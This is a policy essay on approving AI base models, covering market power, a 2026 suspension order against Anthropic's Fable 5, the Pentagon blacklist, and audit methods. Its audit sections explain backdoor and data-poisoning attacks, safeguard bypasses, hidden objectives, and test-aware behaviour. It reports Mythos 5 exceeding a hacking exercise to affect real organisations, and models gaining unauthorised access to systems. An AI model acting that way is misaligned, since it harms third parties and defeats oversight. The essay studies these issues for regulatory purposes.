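Checks that don't rely on a language model can provide some protection. There is no obvious reason why a pharmacist, or a simple program that compares each dose with the patient's current prescription, would make the same mistakes as the assistant. The authority could also stagger updates, keeping half of the hospitals on the previous version for a few weeks while any new faults show up in the others. Staggering would have exposed fewer aircraft to the Airbus fault, but when an update corrects something dangerous, the hospitals that update last stay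 exposed for longest.

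## Who gains power when someone decides which models are approved?

Approving several models only partly protects against a shared flaw, and someone still has to choose them. Whoever chooses them decides which developers can sell to thousands of firms, and whether a firm has to withdraw a product because the model it uses is no longer approved.

### Approval costs and captive customers

The market was concentrated before anyone proposed an approved list. In April 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving six companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It worried that firms controlling chips, data or popular products could shut out rivals. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly,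 because training is very expensive and serving another customer is cheap. They expected strong competition among less capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan still counted five to ten American frontier firms in 2025, so a monopoly was not inevitable, but a badly designed approval scheme could help create one.

The cost of a review matters most to small developers. A $1 million review would barely affect a frontier developer, but a university group that had trained a medical model for $200,000 would pay five times that amount to have it reviewed.

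Approval can also penalise the first company to apply. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to seek American approval for a new type of medical device waited about seven months (34%) longer than the companies that followed. Small firms were less likely to go first. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, and waits were shorter once the regulator had published objective guidelines.

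Builders might drop small suppliers out of caution. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the EU began enforcing its data protection law in 2018, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of this effect faded within the year, though it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. A hospital that feared its model might lose approval could similarly choose the best-known developer.

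Supporters of approval can reply that those who build on base models far outnumber those who develop them, and would gain from a shared review. A certificate could also help an unknown developer, because a hospital would no longer have to rely on reputation. Both sides may be right, since approval could make base models harder to sell but easier to build on.

This reply is much weaker if the law requires everyone to use the same model. Suppose the health firm earns $1 million a year from its assistant, pays $100,000 for access to the model and spends $700,000 on everything else. If there are rival models, a supplier that tripled its price would probably lose the firm as a customer. If there is only one legal model, its owner could charge almost $300,000 and still leave the firm with a profit. An owner with its own hospital assistant might charge even more, to drive out a competitor.

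Governments already regulate monopolies such as electricity networks. They could likewise cap the price of a mandatory model, make its owner serve all builders on equal terms, and forbid the owner from favouring its own products. Price caps would be harder to set for AI than for electricity. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, so a cap based on last year's costs could be far too high. Keeping several competing suppliers on the list would be simpler.

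### Howard's case for open weights

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that controlling model development would concentrate power dangerously. He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop or deploy them.

The argument is that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. A regulator that insists on safe models must therefore keep the weights from the public and let people use only a restricted service. The developer's staff would still have the full model, which they could study, retrain and use to build better models. If AI became extremely powerful, this advantage would grow, and everyone else would have a strong reason to steal the weights or seek a job with access to them.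 A licensing board that decided who could build such models might become the most powerful group in the world.

Howard accepts that the damage would be tolerable if AI is only moderately important. Howard's objection concerns the case that most worries supporters of licensing, in which AI becomes more powerful than any earlier technology. He would instead regulate risky uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and let many people use open models to find and fix weaknesses.

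Supporters of approval answer that some harms are too large to deal with after the fact. A developer cannot recall published weights or stop others from removing their safeguards. Defenders also don't always benefit as much as attackers. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but protecting a population from a new pathogen takes much longer. Howard is right that developing a model cannot be harmful until someone uses it, but a developer can start using a model internally as soon as training ends.

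The objection is strongest against a rule that bans all open frontier models and weaker against one that bans only certain dangerous knowledge, some of which developers could filter out of the training data.

Unequal access of the kind Howard predicted already exists. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use for hacking. A few trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive work. This gives defenders a head start, but Anthropic, and soon afterwards a government, chose who counted as a defender.

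### The order that switched off Fable 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees and people living in the United States, from using two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that export controls work poorly for cloud services because customers can disguise their location and an American can forward the model's answers to anyone.

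The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately require a single company to get a licence for certain exports, effective immediately. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

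It is doubtful that these powers extend to people who only use a model online. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it. But Fable's customers received answers, not weights, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Harvard Law Review finds it hard to call this a release, even though customers could use the answers to train other models through distillation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal framework plausible on its face, because some answers might count as controlled technology, but also notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because it considered existing law inadequate.

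The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic later tested the one case in which Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a vulnerability, and found that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 alone gave very little protection. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government never published its evidence.

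Customers lost access without warning. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for attorneys, employed Canadian developers in Canada. In a lawsuit filed on 23 June, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A company seeking urgent relief has a strong incentive to describe its losses that way, and it could presumably have used an older model in the meantime. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models for dangers, also lost access.

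On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

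### What an approved list would need to avoid a repeat

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few finished products can have depended on it. The health firm would be much worse off if it had spent two years building on an approved model and the model then lost its approval. Even if the firm had downloaded the weights, so that nobody could switch them off, using them would be illegal. If no other model was approved, the firm would have to shut down its assistant. If others were approved, it could switch to one of them, but only after testing the assistant again. An authority could reduce this risk by letting builders clear a fallback model in advance.

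Bullock describes the order as a de facto licensing regime with no due process for the company, and considers this a serious problem even if the decision was justified. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that private, one-off orders leave the industry and the public unsure what the threat is. The government's reason for singling out Anthropic was also unclear. Rozenshtein notes reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

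A statute could require the authority to publish its grounds for suspension in advance, give the developer written reasons, and apply the same test to every comparable model. It could also guarantee a quick appeal to an independent body and, when the danger is not too urgent, give builders time to switch to another model.

Governments will sometimes need to act before a hearing, and publishing the details of a bypass could help attackers, but neither problem justifies an open-ended secret order. A law could allow an emergency suspension for, say, seven days while a judge or independent expert panel examined the evidence in private. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

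### The Pentagon's blacklist

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over what the company would let customers do with its models, whereas the Fable 5 order was at least about a possible weakness in a model. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that buying AI from the company posed a risk to the military supply chain, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Hegseth made a parallel designation under a second law and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. President Trump banned the company's products across the government.

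Courts have so far disagreed about the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under the second law and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports Lin's view that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had no lawful basis for such broad measures. Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

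On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said the full court would probably rehear the case.

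The majority's concern is reasonable for a military buyer, which needs to know that its tools will work. A national approved list has much broader effects than a purchasing decision because it also determines what hospitals and banks can use. If a minister could remove a model for reasons unrelated to its safety, a developer would have to consider the government's wishes in every dispute. In March the government punished Anthropic for setting restrictions that were too strict, and in June it acted because the company's safeguards seemed too weak. The two positions can be consistent because they concern different uses, but a developer could not have learned from any published standard how to satisfy both.

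### Who pays the examiners?

An industry-funded approval body, as Hassabis proposes, would be further from politicians but closer to the companies it judges. *Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator starts to serve the industry it supervises. Howard considers licensing especially vulnerable to it, because established companies would benefit from strict entry rules and officials who don't understand AI would have to defer to those who build it. Howard also quotes Stanford policy expert Marietje Schaake as saying that Congress would laugh at a bank's chief executive who proposed that banks write their own rules.

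An industry can capture its regulators even when it acts in good faith. After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A bypass scores lower if other widely available tools can already do the same thing, which was Anthropic's main argument in defence of Fable 5. This is a sensible way to measure added risk, but as all models become better at hacking, a bypass that would be alarming today could come to count as minor. Governments have no agreed standard of their own, so they could easily adopt the industry's.

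Private auditors have a more direct conflict of interest. Bullock warns that because AI companies pay their own auditors under the Illinois law, auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The Great American AI Act draft would let CAISI set rules on conflicts of interest, require auditors to disclose their funding, and revoke licences. Bullock thinks this could work but criticises the draft for protecting whistleblowers only when they report a violation of federal law. The draft would not protect an employee who reported a serious but legal danger.

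There is good experimental evidence that changing who pays auditors can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

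An AI authority could copy this by charging developers a fixed fee and assigning the auditors itself. The repeat checks would be harder to copy, because two competent teams can get similar measurements from the same chimney but might disagree about whether a model is safe.

Hassabis's plan is based on FINRA, which relies on government oversight to limit its members' influence. The Securities and Exchange Commission can review FINRA's decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the commission had a chance to review the case. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the American market might well face the same challenge.

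### Would a shared model narrow people's views?

Approval could also give a few organisations influence over opinion. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to public opinion surveys with those of 60 groups of Americans. The gap between the models and a typical group was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some groups, including people over 65, were poorly represented by every model.

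Models can also influence the people who use them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), roughly 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it. If millions of people used assistants with the same slant, even a small effect on each could matter in a close election.

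Competition between developers doesn't guarantee variety. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 50 times each to write a metaphor about time. Most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. An approved list of five models might therefore offer much less than five times the variety of a list of one.

Models built on the same base can still express different opinions, because much of a model's apparent viewpoint comes from post-training. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and found that most leaned left of centre. Base models scored close to the centre, though their answers were often incoherent. Rozado could also push versions of a single OpenAI model to the left or the right with modest fine-tuning. These results come from older models, but they suggest that the rules on modifying models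 affect the variety of opinions as much as the number of approved models does. China's full filing discourages such changes, while a short safety test would leave builders much more room to alter a model's tone and opinions.

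## How would an auditor decide whether a base model or component should be approved?

An audit of a base model would probably start with the training data. It would then test what the model can do and how it behaves, search for hidden flaws, check the security of the weights, and repeat some of this work after updates. Current methods can measure common failures fairly well, but they are much weaker at ruling out failures that are rare or that someone has deliberately hidden.

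### Checking the training data

China's GB/T 45654-2025, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets unusually precise thresholds for checking data. A provider must sample each data source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Later, an assessor checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type (text, images, audio or video) by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software also checks at least 10% of all the data, and 98% of that must pass.

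A sample of 4,000 is large enough to measure a common problem. If 160 items fail, which is the most the standard allows, the true share of bad items is probably between 3.4% and 4.6%. A collection of a billion documents could therefore meet the standard with around 40 million bad ones.

The same sample is almost useless for detecting deliberate poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents, but not 100, were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and a more complicated behaviour or a much larger model might require more documents.

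The poisoned text made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data. If all items are about the same length, a check of 4,000 items would find 0.006 poisoned ones on average. An assessor would have to read about 1.9 million items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The software check would cover about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, but it looks for illegal and harmful content and could easily pass a page of gibberish.

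The auditor also has to trust that the files it samples are the ones the developer used. Under the Chinese standard, assessors check samples of licences, purchase contracts and collection records. These checks make careless record-keeping easy to spot, but a developer could hide a dataset by leaving it out of the records.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability test is much better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model breaks into a test computer, the auditor knows it has that ability, but if it fails, the auditor knows only that it failed with those instructions, tools and number of attempts. More attempts and fine-tuning reduce this doubt but can't remove it.

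The auditor also has to decide how much ability is too much. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disagreed with Anthropic about this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The reviewers had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and a lot of other unpublished data, so missing information probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

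Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company had also changed that threshold, and another for new biological and chemical weapons, since its previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise its own thresholds, but an approval authority would need to set the thresholds itself and publish them before a review begins.

A capability test can also reveal dangerous behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the true rate in that setting was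 probably between 11% and 35%. Forty-three runs were enough to find a problem this frequent, but they can't show how often the model would do the same in ordinary use with its safeguards on.

### Testing how a model behaves

The Chinese standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 safety risks, with monthly updates. An assessor draws at random at least 1,000 questions whose answers people will judge and at least 1,000 whose answers software will judge. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. The assessor also draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

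An overall pass mark can hide a serious weakness. The bank needs only 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and 20 on each of the others. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 each on promoting terrorism, promoting ethnic hatred, and promoting violence or pornography. A model that failed all 150 and passed everything else would score about 92.5%. An authority could prevent this by setting a pass mark for each risk, but it would need far more than 20 questions per risk, because the true failure rate of a model that passed 20 out of 20 could still be as high as 14%.

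The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model, then test it again. This is a sensible way to develop a model, but it would make an audit that used the same questions unreliable, because the model might have learned the answers without becoming safer in general. The assessment method does not call for a separate, secret set of questions, but an authority would get more reliable results by keeping its own.

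### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor draws 2,000 conversations at random from the hospital assistant's real use and finds no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^2000

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.15%. At that rate, an assistant with 20,000 conversations a year would give 30 dangerous answers in that time, and a model used a billion times would fail 1.5 million times.

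| Random trials, all without failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. An auditor can use software to check millions of answers, but then also needs to know how often the software misses a bad one.

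Sampling is more useful for a component with one narrow task. If a safety filter misses 100 of 2,000 dangerous answers in a test, its true miss rate is probably between 4% and 6%. That is precise enough to compare two vendors if the test answers resemble those the filter will screen in the hospital.

The calculation doesn't apply to the Chinese test, because the test's questions are meant to provoke failures. A model that fails 10% of them might fail far less often in ordinary conversations, but nobody can work out that lower rate from the test score.

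A model's average failure rate in tests understates the risk from people who are trying to make it fail. If a model wrongly complies with 5% of dangerous requests, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Random testing is also unlikely to find a backdoor that someone planted deliberately. If the trigger is a string of ten letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and a billion random guesses would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who knows the trigger needs only one attempt. Models may also recognise tests and behave better in them than in real use.

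A very large search can also miss incidents if it leaves out relevant records. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company had used an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff found the missing records in August, while preparing material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The company would probably have kept believing that its first search was complete if it hadn't been preparing to show its records to outsiders.

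### Searching for backdoors

There are mathematical limits to what an auditor can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount. One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, it has no feasible way to find even one case where the model behaves differently from one without the backdoor.

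Access to the weights doesn't always help an auditor find a backdoor. For two fairly simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. Both proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this to deeper networks. Its backdoor lets the trainer alter any input substantially while the model treats it as almost unchanged. Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor could barely tell the model from an honestly trained one. But the proof requires a first layer of fixed random numbers and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences. Ordinary language models don't meet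 these conditions, so auditors might still be able to find every backdoor in them. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider who doesn't know the secret could do better than the backdoor's owner.

An auditor's chances of finding a backdoor may depend on who planted it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. It proves that if a model can learn the trigger rule from such examples, a defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can learn it too. In experiments on four language models, the defender could learn the trigger rule of every backdoor that worked. But the defender needs examples of the trigger in action, and an auditor who has those already knows that there is a backdoor.

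Developers have more ways to tamper with a model than outsiders who slip documents into the training data, because they also control the random numbers used in training and can edit the weights directly. If the authority doesn't trust the developer, it could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the training followed an agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, which would be a very large burden for a frontier model.

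Practical tools can still find some backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits three weaknesses: triggers attract an unusual amount of the model's attention, incomplete triggers often activate the backdoor, and backdoored models tend to repeat parts of their poisoned training data. The scanner gets a model to leak this data, then ranks phrases by how likely they are to be triggers.

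A backdoor scanner tested by Microsoft detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 21%. The scanner needs access to a model's weights, and Microsoft tested it only on models with no more than 14 billion parameters. It works best when a trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code in many different ways would be harder to find. Microsoft recommends using it only as one of several defences.

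*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that looks for prompts close to a trigger. In one test, a backdoor disabled a model's safeguards when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method found prompts about playing an archaic character to get around safeguards, but none activated the backdoor. An auditor could use such a clue to decide where to look next, but it would be weak grounds for rejecting a model.

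Chinese assessors mostly check paperwork to judge how a provider handles backdoors. They look for a technical plan for detecting them and records showing that the provider searched and dealt with what it found. The standard sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider with a poor scanner could pass.

### Searching for hidden aims

A model can also have an unwanted aim that needs no trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue whatever its training's scoring system mistakenly rewarded, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. This suggests that access matters a lot, but only one team had restricted access, so its failure might also have been due to a lack of skill or bad luck.

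In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. The agent examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time when the agent used only ordinary conversation, and 58.0% of the time when it used its best tool. With that tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

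Tools for reading a model's internal activity did less well overall. One meant to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3%. These results don't contradict the 2025 exercise, because the agent never saw the training data, which may have been what helped the successful teams most.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had created the behaviour. The best tool identified 86.6% of the behaviours in one group of models that had learned them from written descriptions. Its advantage largely disappeared in models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and then received stronger training against confessing. A real developer wouldn't know which case its model resembled.

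An approval decision would be harder than this test because an authority would also have to recognise when a model has no planted behaviour. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour and only had to identify it. If a model had none, ten guesses about it would all be false alarms. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger model might do considerably better.

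### Securing the weights and checking updates

An auditor can record exactly which model it examined by calculating the model file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The health firm could then calculate the hash of its downloaded copy and check that it matches the auditor's. Such tampering is the main concern with open-weight models.

If the developer keeps the weights private, the auditor also has to consider theft. It can check who has access, read the logs and hire people to try to break in. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed five levels of security for model weights, the highest of which should withstand the most capable governments. The Chinese standard is more modest and calls for providers to keep the computers that train a model separate from those that serve it, either physically or through software. A failed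 break-in attempt shows only that this team did not get in during the time it had, and no inspection can prove that nobody has already stolen a copy.

When the developer updates the model, the hash shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. The auditor can repeat its tests, but small samples often miss moderate changes. Suppose an update raises the failure rate on a safety test from 2% to 3%. If the auditor asks a different set of 1,000 questions before and after the update, it has only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. It would need about 3,800 questions each time for an 80% chance. Reusing the same questions makes changes easier to detect, but the developer could train on them.

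The EU's one-third rule for modified models would be far too high a threshold for deciding when to repeat tests. In China, assessors check that a provider has recorded a new safety assessment after every important update. The short safety tests that would suit modified models could also be run after each of the developer's own updates, with a full review whenever the developer adds a new ability.

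### Who audits, and what they can see

Outside evaluators have often tested only a finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model may already have caused harm inside the developer, as in the 2026 Hugging Face hack, which Apollo traces to a much earlier stage of development. Much of the risk also depends on how the developer monitors its models and responds to warnings, which evaluators can't learn from testing the weights.

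METR has started to examine companies as well as models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In May, METR (2026) also found that a February risk report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected the company to update the report. Outside reviewers can apparently improve the evidence even without the power to block a model.

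In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

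Reviewers of Anthropic's report guessed that the company was right about the low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. An approval based mainly on a model's limited capabilities should expire quickly, because the next model may be more capable.

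Days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have closer access for later work, similar to that of employees. The company compared the arrangement to that of examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the staff's reports but cannot veto the reports.

OpenAI followed in November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work is narrower. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. They will look at training, testing and OpenAI's own use of its models, and at whether the models' written reasoning would reveal such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded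 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, on OpenAI's premises, of how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

The assessors publish their own findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo also obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which would help readers judge how much to trust a favourable report.

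Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

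None of these assessors can refuse to approve a model, and each needs a company's consent for access. An approval authority would need a legal right to see the weights, training records and logs of internal use, and to publish its reasons without the developer's permission. It would also need many more people, since Apollo's project alone amounts to two person-years of work on one question at one developer. A regulator with 23 staff for each base model could manage several such investigations, but no regulator could do the same for each of thousands of derived models.

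### What a certificate could honestly state

Approval depends on how much remaining risk the authority will accept for a particular use. A failure rate of up to 0.15% might be acceptable for advice about mild rashes but not about doses of a dangerous drug. The certificate should therefore give results and their limits, so that a builder can compare them with its own product. The certificate for the base model in the hospital's assistant might contain the following entries, with invented results.

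| Entry | What it might state |
|---|---|
| Version | The model's name and release date, and the hash of its weights |
| Behaviour tests | No dangerous answers in 2,000 random English conversations about general health; failure rate no higher than 0.15% at 95% confidence |
| Capability tests | Did not reach the authority's threshold for biological weapons in 5,000 attempts, including attempts after fine-tuning |
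| Search for hidden flaws | A scanner for fixed-response backdoors found none; other types remain possible |
| Examiners' access | Weights, samples of the training data and internal test results; no access to logs of internal use |
| Assumed uses | General health information in English, with a named filter and no connection to patient records |
| Not covered | Other languages, fine-tuned versions and new tools |
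| Expiry | After six months, or earlier if the weights change or someone finds a serious way around the safeguards |

The approval covers only these assumed uses, so it would not cover the assistant with the records tool added. The expiry date depends partly on a judgement about how fast attackers and testing methods will improve. A six-month approval would be short for a drug, but in that time testers may find bypasses that nobody knew about when the authority approved the model.

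## How could a regulator check what a system runs on, and enforce the rule?

A certificate for one version of a model is useful only if someone can check that the hospital's assistant runs that version. The simplest check takes a few minutes on an ordinary computer, while the most ambitious would need chips that nobody has built.

### Hashes and signatures

If the health firm downloads the approved model, it can compare the file's hash with the one on the certificate. Even a tiny change to the weights changes the hash. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. The authority signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Software companies have protected their updates this way for decades, and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing AI models in 2025.

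A hash can't show whether a change is harmless or dangerous. Once the health firm fine-tunes the model on its clinical conversations, the hash no longer matches, although the firm has done nothing wrong. The same happens if it compresses the weights to run them on cheaper chips. An inspector with only a hash couldn't tell the assistant from one built on a banned model.

The check can also pass when it shouldn't. A firm can fine-tune a model with a small add-on that leaves the original file unchanged. That file will still match the certificate, even though the add-on may have removed the model's safeguards, so an inspector needs the hash of every file the system loads.

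A firm that rents the model has no file to check and must trust the provider. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024, and found that the answers from 11 differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Compression may explain many of these differences, but customers of those 11 services weren't getting exactly the published model.

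### Bills of materials

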